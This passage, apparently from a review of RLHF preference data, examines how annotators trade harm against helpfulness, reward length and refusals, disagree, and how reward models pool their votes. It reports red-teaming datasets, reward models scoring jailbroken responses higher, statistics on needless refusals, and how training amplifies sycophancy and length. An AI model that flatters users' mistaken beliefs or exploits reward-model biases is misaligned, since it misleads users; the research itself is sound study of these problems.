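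Money alone may not be enough to make annotators check carefully. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who checked AI-generated annotations showed a weak tendency to under-report errors, which saved them work. Offering performance-based payments to the best annotators made no meaningful difference.

If annotators notice errors but forgive them, more time for checking won't help, and the project needs a rule about how much truth should count, such as putting correctness first and using style only to break ties. If they like a confident tone for its own sake, the project could rewrite both responses in the same tone before showing them, or control for tone as Arena does for length. If they prefer responses that agree with their false beliefs, the project could use annotators who don't hold those beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward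 agreement when the user needed correcting.

Some remedies affect both attention and priorities. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the people who checked for errors also gave overall scores. In almost every case, these scores were more closely related to the errors than scores from people who hadn't checked. Searching for errors may have helped them notice more, or the checklist may have suggested that errors should matter.

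The same problem affects the test suggested earlier, in which half the annotators get a note about the nonexistent train. They learn of the error from the note, but they can also infer that the researchers care about it. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some annotators a general reminder that accuracy matters, without mentioning the train. If only the specific note reduced the plan's votes, the annotators had probably missed the error.

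## How is harm weighed against helpfulness?

When a user asks for something harmful, the response that helps the user most may hurt somebody else. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, gives the example of a user whose company faces a government lawsuit and who asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. One response explains how to pay through an intermediary, while the other warns that bribery is illegal and suggests hiring a lawyer.

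In the day-trip example, the nonexistent train harms the user who asked for the plan. Here most of the harm falls on other people, and the user has little reason to count it.

### What a vote on a refusal can mean

If annotators prefer the response that suggests a lawyer, they may have rejected the other one because it helps someone commit a crime, or they may think a lawyer is more useful to a company in legal trouble. If they prefer the instructions for bribery, they may not care about the harm, or they may have found the refusal preachy.

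An even split is just as ambiguous, because a single preference label can't distinguish a strong conflict between criteria from no difference between the responses. If a refusal loses 2.0 in log-odds for being less helpful than a harmful response and gains 2.0 for being safer, it wins half the time. It also wins half the time against a garbled response that neither helps nor harms anyone.

People also dislike refusals for reasons unrelated to harm. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variance in how ethically appropriate participants found the response, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Participants reacted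 worst to direct refusals, and among responses that held something back, they disliked partial compliance least. Some annotators who vote against a refusal are therefore probably reacting to how curt it is.

### Letting software find the features

Most of the studies described so far measured features that the researchers had chosen in advance, such as length or tone. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had software look for the features instead. Their method has four steps:

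1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract B's embedding from A's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that must reconstruct each difference from only a few of its 32 features, about four per pair on average. The limit pushes each feature towards one recurring contrast, such as a refusal against a full answer.
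3. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe the contrast in a few words. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the team discards the feature if the results don't match the network's values.
4. Predict the annotators' choices by logistic regression from one feature at a time, controlling for the difference in word count.

Unlike Arena's style control, the regression doesn't account for which model wrote each response, so its estimate for refusing may partly reflect other weaknesses of the models that refuse often. Each feature also has its own regression, so similar features can pick up the same effect.

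Movva and colleagues tested how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They measured AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random pair in which annotators preferred response A above a random pair in which they preferred response B, so 0.5 is chance. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over chance.

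Results varied widely around that average. The features achieved 93% of the gain on Arena's votes but only 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset, so they miss most of what a reward model can predict about the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons annotators wrote for their choices in the Community Alignment dataset. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. Three outside researchers checked 47 features and found all of them understandable and 41 useful.

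### Opposite verdicts on refusing

The datasets disagree sharply about refusals:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
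| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |

Each change is the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when the other response has it. A change of −31 means the refusing response wins about 35% of the time. By the same calculation, the refusing response wins about 57% of the time in HH-RLHF and 67% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

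The Arena average includes many mild cases. The refusal feature was active in 16% of pairs, but an AI judge found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, voters almost always chose the response that complied, even when that response was highly sexual or toxic.

However, this doesn't show that Arena voters would accept instructions for a serious crime. Most of the examples that Movva and colleagues publish are requests for sexual or grotesque fiction. One user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who had evidently eaten the other passengers, and it isn't clear that a refusal would have protected anyone. Movva and colleagues call the preference potentially unsafe, which is fair for some of their examples, but voters may also have been objecting to needless refusals.

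### Why the datasets disagree

The clash is partly due to the instructions. For harmful requests, Anthropic's crowdworkers were red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and had to pick the more harmful of two responses rather than the one they preferred overall. The dataset, HH-RLHF, counts the other response as the winner. Arena asks voters which response they prefer, so its figure reflects a trade-off between harm and helpfulness that HH-RLHF's red-teaming labels never required.

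Refusing won only 57% of the time in HH-RLHF, which is surprising given instructions like these. One reason may be that both responses were harmful in many pairs, so neither was a clear refusal. The network's features also capture little of what predicts choices in this dataset, and the effect of harm may be spread over several of them.

PKU-SafeRLHF is a better comparison with Arena because Movva and colleagues used a version with one label covering both helpfulness and harm, so both datasets record overall preferences. Refusals still won about 67% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 35% on Arena. However, the PKU-SafeRLHF annotators had written guidelines on harm and had already checked each response for it.

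The requests also came from different sources. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote theirs to test the model, and language models wrote most of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, so presumably few of these annotators wanted the answers. An Arena voter who asks for an erotic story probably wants to read one, and a refusal denies them that. Users who never make such requests rarely see refusals to vote on, so the −31 reflects the preferences of users who do make them more than those of Arena's users as a whole.

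PRISM's large effect also suggests that how annotators weigh harm against helpfulness depends on the request. Its participants discussed contentious but legitimate subjects, such as abortion and religion, where a refusal prevents little harm. They strongly preferred informative answers and rated responses that declined to give an opinion 14 points lower.

The annotators also differed. Anthropic hired crowdworkers, mostly in the US, while the Peking team employed 28 full-time annotators and showed them safety labels suggested by GPT-4. Arena's voters are anonymous volunteers. They also liked flippant jokes, which Anthropic's crowdworkers disliked, so the two groups may have different tastes in general.

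Finally, the responses came from different models. Anthropic mostly used versions of one 52-billion-parameter model, and the Peking team used small models derived from Meta's Llama. Arena uses models from many companies, so a voter can often compare one company's refusal with another's fluent answer.

These datasets differ in all of these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most. Researchers could test the effect of instructions by showing new annotators Arena pairs in which one response refuses. Half would say which response they prefer, and half would say which is better, considering harm to other people. If the refusals won 35% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, the instructions alone would explain much of the gap between the datasets.

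### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues tried to remove the preference against refusals from a reward model. They took the 1,000 Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, switched the winner and the loser, and trained the model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. The paper's abstract gives this rise of 37 percentage points as "37%".

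Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to favour unsafe responses. The corrected model still chose wrongly more than half the time. Its accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

The votes came from two Arena releases, which had roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons before filtering. Changing a small share of the labels removed much of the unsafe preference, so a developer could make this repair with little work.

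When Movva and colleagues recalculated the leaderboard with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The case for reversing votes is weaker here. The new labels record the researchers' judgment that the refusal should have won, not any voter's preference. A developer has good reason to overrule users who want harmful content, but a leaderboard presented as showing what users prefer becomes less accurate if its operators reverse votes they disapprove of. A separate safety score would preserve both the users' votes and the researchers' judgments.

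### One label for each kind of request

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in separate conversations. Some crowdworkers asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke harm and picked the more harmful one. The initial data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

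Anthropic found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. The helpfulness models tended to favour the more harmful response to dangerous requests, and the harmlessness models tended to favour the less helpful response to ordinary ones. This is strong evidence that the two goals conflict. But no pair of responses was labelled for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so we can't tell from the data how much harm an annotator would accept for a given amount of help.

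The red-teaming labels also don't show whether the less harmful response was any good. To find out, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the winning responses:

| What the winning response was like | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question | 44.5% |
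| Still harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Only about one in eight of the preferred responses was one that a developer would want a model to imitate. Chehbouni and colleagues classified the responses themselves, and other readers might classify some differently, but the acceptable share is so low that modest disagreements wouldn't change the overall finding. They don't blame the crowdworkers, since picking a failed response over a toxic one is reasonable when those are the only choices.

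Some of the requests weren't harmful. One crowdworker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Anthropic had left "harmful" undefined because it hoped for varied data. The soup request counts as much in the labels as one about a violent crime.

Anthropic had noticed a related problem in its early assistants, which often recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team thought this happened because a model can score well on harmlessness just by learning when to refuse, which is easier than learning to help. They wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. But crowdworkers had always chosen the worse response and continued the conversation from there, so the later turns contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

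Anthropic recommended that future projects have annotators choose the best response instead. But in early trials, crowdworkers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful responses and then pick the least harmful one.

### Two labels on the same pair

Ji and colleagues had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pair of responses. Annotators first checked each response on its own against 19 kinds of harm, and graded any harm as minor, moderate or severe. They then compared the two responses on each criterion, and also gave an overall preference. Checking each response separately fixes a weakness of the red-teaming labels, because a response preferred only for being less harmful is still labeled unsafe.

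The guidelines tell annotators to judge safety separately from how correct and informative a response is and how well it follows instructions. In one example, two responses explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one counts as better because it gives the same information in fewer words. This separation keeps the helpfulness label from becoming a second harm label.

The separate labels for helpfulness and harm reveal conflicts that an overall preference would hide. In one published pair, both responses explain how to break into a government database. Annotators judged the first more helpful and the second less harmful. If they had recorded only an overall preference for the first, nobody could tell from the data that it was also the more harmful response.

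In the bribery example, annotators judged the response that suggested a lawyer to be both more helpful and less harmful. The helpfulness judgment may be fair, because legal advice could serve the company better than a crime. But it could also be a halo effect, with disapproval of the bribe lowering the other response's helpfulness rating.

Annotators seem to agree more when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trained models on separate labels for the two, reported agreement of 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% for a single label covering both. The lower agreement on the single label is consistent with people weighing harm differently. But annotators disagreed about a third of the time even when judging only one criterion, so different weights are probably not the main reason they disagree.

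### Harms that annotators miss

A separate harm label only helps if annotators can recognise the harm. That is fairly easy when a response explains how to bribe someone, but much harder when a harmful response is kind, well written and answers an innocent message.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. If a user is upset because a friend cancelled dinner, and concludes that the friend doesn't care about them, a response can comfort the user without agreeing with that conclusion. Chi and colleagues say a response "endorses" when it agrees with the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people, or when it intensifies the emotion. They worry that endorsement could entrench the user's distress.

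GPT-5.6 responded to 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two AI judges scored the responses. Both roles made the model more soothing, but the friend endorsed the user's view more than the default did, and the therapist endorsed it less.

Then 94 American adults rated 90 of the responses with a simplified version of the same checklist. Two raters from a professional counselling programme independently assessed 60 of those responses and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 (60%). The lay raters were looking for endorsement, so annotators giving only an overall preference might well notice less.

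The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference ratings do not capture endorsement. The result is consistent with this but fairly weak evidence for it, because the two roles differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations. With a difference that small, lay raters could reward or punish endorsement somewhat without producing a visible gap between the two averages. Checking whether individual responses with more endorsement got higher or lower helpfulness ratings would be more informative.

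The detection result is also uncertain because, with only 30 instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Lay raters did only slightly better at noticing when a response offered a new perspective (67%), so endorsement may not be unusually hard to spot. Even the trained raters agreed with each other only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

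Endorsement isn't always harmful, either. A user who was mistreated may need to hear that it was wrong, and Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the responses affected people. To find out whether lay raters are missing a real harm, researchers would have to follow users over time and see whether those who receive more endorsement stay upset longer.

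## Do annotators know their own weights, and do they share them?

Asking people what they care about is simpler than inferring it by regression, and many chatbots already invite users to describe the answers they want. But people may not know what influences their choices, and one person's priorities may be a poor guide to another's. PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues analysed, is useful here because its participants stated their priorities before they rated responses.

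### What people said and what they rewarded

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants used sliders to rate how important it was for an AI model to be helpful, factual, well written, safe, creative, open to different viewpoints and in line with their own values. Helpfulness, factuality and good writing each averaged between 86 and 90 out of 100, while agreement with the participant's values averaged only 54.

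Most participants then chatted with some of the 21 models and rated their answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. Kirk and colleagues gave participants no definition of a good answer. They told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

Length had a large effect anyway. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 of these responses, comparing each only with others to the same prompt and adjusting for the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. The table gives the change in rating when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same:

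| Feature | Rating points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey had no questions about length, layout or refusals. Later in each conversation, participants compared pairs of responses from a single model, and length was worth 1.84 points in those comparisons. This figure may be smaller partly because the responses in each pair were more alike, since participants also gave them more similar ratings.

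The result for caution phrases need not contradict participants' average rating of 81 for the importance of safety. The measure only counts wording such as "be careful" or "seek professional advice", which does little to make most answers safer.

### Priorities compared with ratings

Chen and colleagues tested whether people reward what they say they care about by letting each weight depend on the participant's priorities:

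weight on a feature = average weight + γ × stated importance of the matching criterion

Stated importance is measured relative to each participant's other answers, because so many scores were near the top of the scale. A γ of 1 for helpfulness would mean that participants who rated its importance one standard deviation above their own average gave one extra rating point to relevance, the matching text measure. Across the seven criteria, γ averaged 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so stated priorities did not detectably predict the weights on the text measures.

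Chen and colleagues got a different result when they measured the same criteria by other participants' average opinion of the model that wrote a response, rather than by analysing the response's text. With this measure, γ averaged 0.93. For example, participants who gave factuality high priority gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people found factual. A general liking for good models doesn't explain this, because γ averaged −0.06 when Chen and colleagues matched each priority with opinions of the models on a different criterion.

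### Do people lack self-insight?

The result for text measures could mean that people don't know what they reward, or that the measurement was poor. Taken alone, it would suggest the first explanation, which fits the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often explain their judgments with plausible theories about what should have mattered. The result for opinions of the models makes poor measurement at least as likely.

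The text measure for factuality counts numbers and capitalised words. Participants saw responses with more of these as barely more factual (a standardised association of 0.01), though they did see longer responses as more factual (0.09). Caring about facts gives someone no reason to prefer responses with more capital letters. The measures for helpfulness and safety did no better at tracking what participants perceived. The measures for good writing and diversity of viewpoints did track it, but their γs were still only 0.13 and 0.10. The standard errors were 0.26 and 0.21, so the true values could be much larger or even negative.

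The figure of 0.93 has weaknesses too. An average over many raters is less noisy than a property of one response, which could raise γ even if both measured the criterion equally well. The averages also describe models, not individual responses, and a model that did well on one criterion usually did well on the others. When Chen and colleagues removed the component shared across criteria, γ was 0.29, still clearly above zero.

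People could also know what they value without knowing how they judge it. In the lens model, a reader who wants facts may take length as a sign of them. That reader could accurately report caring about facts and might never think to mention length. The reasons participants gave for their choices fit this account, since they closely tracked how well participants thought the response did on the named criterion and were almost unrelated to the measured features. But participants reported these perceptions and reasons together, after choosing, so they may have adjusted one to suit the other.

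Poor measurement is a less likely explanation when people judge cases described by a few stated facts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight facts, such as years on the waiting list. Participants later scored how much each fact had influenced them. The scores matched the choices least well among participants whose choices were most stable, probably because these people relied on very few facts but reported that more had mattered. This is some evidence that people have limited insight into their own judgments, though the task was quite unlike rating chatbots.

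### Asking for shorter answers

PRISM participants also wrote comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests for shorter or longer answers. They found that the requests predicted the weight participants put on length, while participants' relative priorities on the sliders did not.

Each participant's score was the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones. An increase of 1 in this score lowered the weight on length by 6.16 points, slightly more than the average weight of 5.56. By that estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would not reward length. Few people came close to that, as the search found a request for shorter answers from only 7% of participants. It found a request for longer ones from 24%.

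The link was weaker but still clear (3.50 points) when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just describing ratings they had already given. Requests made in the same conversation had no detectable link with its ratings. Perhaps some people preferred the longest answer and then complained that it was too long. The search also missed roughly four out of five requests for shorter answers, mostly indirect ones, so the finding applies mainly to people who stated the preference outright.

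Asking people directly about length is therefore probably a better way to predict how they will react to long answers than asking how much they value helpfulness.

### Stable weights and poor predictions

Personal information barely helped predict which response a participant would rate higher. A model that made the same predictions for everyone picked the higher-rated response in 65.8% of unseen pairs. Adding participants' comments about length and formatting raised this by 0.13 percentage points, as did adding their past liking for particular models. No other personal information helped more, and the sliders gave no detectable gain. A more flexible model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

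Yet people did differ in stable ways. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people put on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal responses.

Predictions can be poor even when people differ stably, because a few conversations provide very little information about one person. A person's weight on length varied between conversations about as much as the average weight varied between people, and each conversation had at most four opening responses from which to estimate it. Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half, estimated the weight separately in each half, and found a correlation of 0.02 between the two estimates. In simulated data with stable differences of the estimated size, the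 correlation was only 0.04, so a correlation near zero is no evidence that everyone weighs length the same.

At a correlation of 0.04, the error variance in each estimate is more than 20 times the variance between people. The typical participant had six conversations. If the error variance is inversely proportional to the number of conversations, each participant would need about 65 for half the variance in the estimates to reflect real differences between people.

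Knowing an annotator's exact weights would often not change which response is predicted to win. For example, a person with a weight of 0.06 on length and a person with a weight of 0.40 would both choose the longer of two otherwise equal responses. Consistent with this, using personal weights made the predicted scores slightly more accurate but did not improve the predicted order.

A later experiment tested personalisation on the participants themselves. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of them two years later. Of these, 92% agreed that the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

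| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings and adapted to the participant | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| No extra training | 22.0% |
| No extra training, but given a description of the participant | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on other people's ratings. Adapting the model to the individual gave a small advantage, which was borderline significant in these first choices and not significant in the rankings participants gave after longer conversations. The model given a description of the participant did worst, largely because it wrote shorter responses.

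### Real disagreement or noise?

The stable differences in how annotators weigh length mean that some of their disagreement reflects real differences in preference. But two annotators can also choose different responses because one is tired, or because neither has much of a preference.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, argue that most disagreement is not simple noise. They studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and identified likely reasons, sometimes several for one pair:

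| Likely source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The remaining categories concern refusals, which caused disagreement mainly in MultiPref. In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and one response was 356 words long and the other 53. Sensible people could easily prefer either one.

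However, Zhang and colleagues inferred these reasons themselves. They don't report how often the same differences appeared in pairs on which annotators agreed. If 38% of those pairs also differed noticeably in detail, the MultiPref figure would be weak evidence of what causes disagreement. The researchers also don't show that an annotator who preferred the long necklace answer would prefer it again.

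Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that annotators always rate the same response consistently. They found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same chatbot reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

They classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from opinion research for answers from people who have no real opinion. Another 14 looked like preferences the participant had formed on the spot. For example, one participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

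These cases don't show how common the problem is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for their inconsistency. Some of the differences in score may also be justified, since participants rated the opening responses side by side and the same greeting could have deserved a lower score when the other models' greetings were better.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is a more direct test. For it, 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers considered the prompts in each of three pairs to be the same request in different words, and 16.7% of annotators' ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

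The paper's headline figure comes from a different analysis of PluriHarms. After Ghafouri and colleagues removed the annotators they considered most inconsistent, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Here they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. The prompts within a theme differed from one another, so someone who rated teasing a cat as mildly harmful and torturing it as extremely harmful could look less consistent than someone who gave both the same score.

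Annotators with less varied ratings also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. The filter may therefore have removed lenient or careful annotators as well as noise. In simulated panels of five, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, while keeping the less consistent half flipped it for 11. The 18.6% figure shows that harm labels depend a good deal on the choice of annotators, but not how many of the original labels were wrong.

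### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgments can separate disagreement from noise. Suppose 20 annotators judge the day-trip pair and ten choose each response. Ten of them might always choose A and the other ten always B, or all 20 might be torn, each choosing A half the time. One judgment per person would look the same in both cases. If they judged the pair again, nobody would switch in the first case, and about half would in the second.

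More generally, if p is the probability that a particular annotator chooses A, then

chance that two annotators disagree = average chance that one annotator switches + 2 × variance of p across annotators

The last term measures real differences between people. If two annotators disagree 40% of the time and a single annotator switches answers 15% of the time, real differences account for the other 25 percentage points. The formula assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer. If they do, they switch less often, and some noise looks like real disagreement.

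Keswani and colleagues used this kind of design in their kidney study. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients' sides of the screen shuffled. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same comparison changed about 6% to 20% of the time. Answers changed least when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and more often when the facts were evenly divided.

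An annotator's choice may therefore be least reliable when criteria conflict. When MultiPref annotators agreed on every criterion but chose opposite winners, some may have been wavering rather than applying different weights.

Repeating a comparison over several sessions can also help distinguish wavering from a change of mind. An annotator who answers A, B, A, B is probably wavering, while one who answers A, A, B, B may have reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues also estimated each person's weights separately for each session. They found 55 participants whose answers were relatively unsteady while their weights stayed fairly stable, and 49 with the opposite pattern. Another 153 were unsteady in both respects, which is hard to interpret because erratic answers also make the estimated weights vary.

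There is less evidence of this kind for AI responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They changed their "slightly better" choices so often that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Participants in PRISM-X weren't fully consistent even within one sitting. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance.

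Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that this adds about 5% to 10% to the cost. This many repeats should be enough to estimate how often annotators switch on average, but not to judge individuals. With 20 repeats, someone who really switches 15% of the time could easily appear to switch from 0% to 30% of the time.

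Repeating the comparison also can't show whether an annotator who consistently chooses A didn't notice that the train doesn't exist or noticed and didn't mind. Researchers would still need the test suggested earlier, in which some annotators get a note about the train.

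## What do reward models and AI judges learn from these verdicts?

Reward models usually learn from choices alone, without any record of who made each choice, what that person noticed or how they weighed the criteria. The annotators' trade-offs still affect the reward model because it is trained to fit their choices, but it outputs a single score that doesn't show those trade-offs.

### One score for annotators who disagree

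Suppose half the annotators favour response A of the day-trip pair by 2 in log-odds because they want a full plan, and the other half favour B by 1 because they mind the nonexistent train. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 27% of the time:

P(A wins) = 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.269 ≈ 0.575

A reward model fitted to these votes gives A a lead of 0.30, the log-odds of a 57.5% win rate. The average of the annotators' own gaps is larger, at (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. The two figures differ because nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time, so a strong preference adds fewer votes than its strength suggests. If the first group favoured A by 4, the average gap would triple to 1.5, but the fitted lead would rise only to 0.51, and it could never pass 0.55 however strongly that group favoured A.

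Pooling also hides the disagreement. The reward model would learn the same lead of 0.30 if every annotator mildly preferred A. A developer might want to treat the two cases differently, since half the users would be better off with B in the case where annotators disagree.

A reward model can even score the wrong response higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer students badly need to know about it. Suppose 80% of users oppose mentioning the grant by 1 in log-odds and 20% favour it by 6. If log-odds measure how much people care, the average favours mentioning the grant by 0.4. But responses that mention it win only 41% of the votes, so the reward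 model scores them 0.34 lower than responses that don't.

### The link to Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, the criterion they were applying and any lapse of attention. They proved that a reward model trained on preferences with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give any response any score.

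Under this rule, the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose response C only tells the day-trip user to check the timetable. The 60% of annotators who miss the error in A rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% who notice it rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most annotators prefer A. Without C in the dataset, it would score A higher.

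Annotators could exploit this. If A's supporters falsely ranked C above B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

Pooling does less damage when the hidden context is ordinary noise that affects every response in the same random way. The reward model then generally ranks responses by their average value to annotators. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that average from comparisons alone. They don't think the low weight on strong preferences is always bad, because giving them full weight could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

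They used Anthropic's 2022 data, in which some labels are for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, to test the effect of pooling. They trained three reward models and gave each one pairs containing a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, meaning a harmful response that a trick prompt had led a model to give.

| Labels used for training | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
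|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred a harmful response a quarter of the time.

The conflict was still detectable in the pooled labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a different kind of reward model, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the pooled labels. A developer could use a drop like this as a warning that the labels mix different standards. Judging each response by the low end of its range reduced the preference for jailbroken responses to 13.4% in the better version, though accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary pooled model's.

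### Why training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference for length or flattery matters little if a developer only uses the reward model to compare existing responses. It matters more in training, because the assistant can write responses with more of whatever raises the reward. Developers usually train for a high reward while penalising the assistant for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal solution to that problem is

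new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose an assistant endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its responses, and endorsing it adds 0.30 to the reward, the same lead as in the first example. With a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by e³, or about 20. After training, the assistant endorses the belief 83% of the time, although the reward model learned this preference from votes that split only 57.5% to 42.5%.

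Responses can also become much longer than those annotators saw. If the assistant's response lengths follow a bell curve and each additional standard deviation of length adds 0.25 to the reward, the same β shifts the average length by 2.5 standard deviations. Halving β doubles the shift. Annotators may have compared few responses that long, so the reward model has to extrapolate, and it may keep rewarding extra words well after people would have tired of them. Accuracy might have a larger weight in the reward, but it is harder to increase than length because an assistant can't state facts it hasn't learned.

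*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when RLHF makes a behaviour more common. Under gentle training, this happens if responses that show the behaviour have a higher average reward than responses that don't. Under stronger training, a few responses with very high rewards can determine whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. The size of the change also depends on how often the original assistant shows the behaviour. If it almost never endorses false beliefs, for example, training has few such responses to reinforce.

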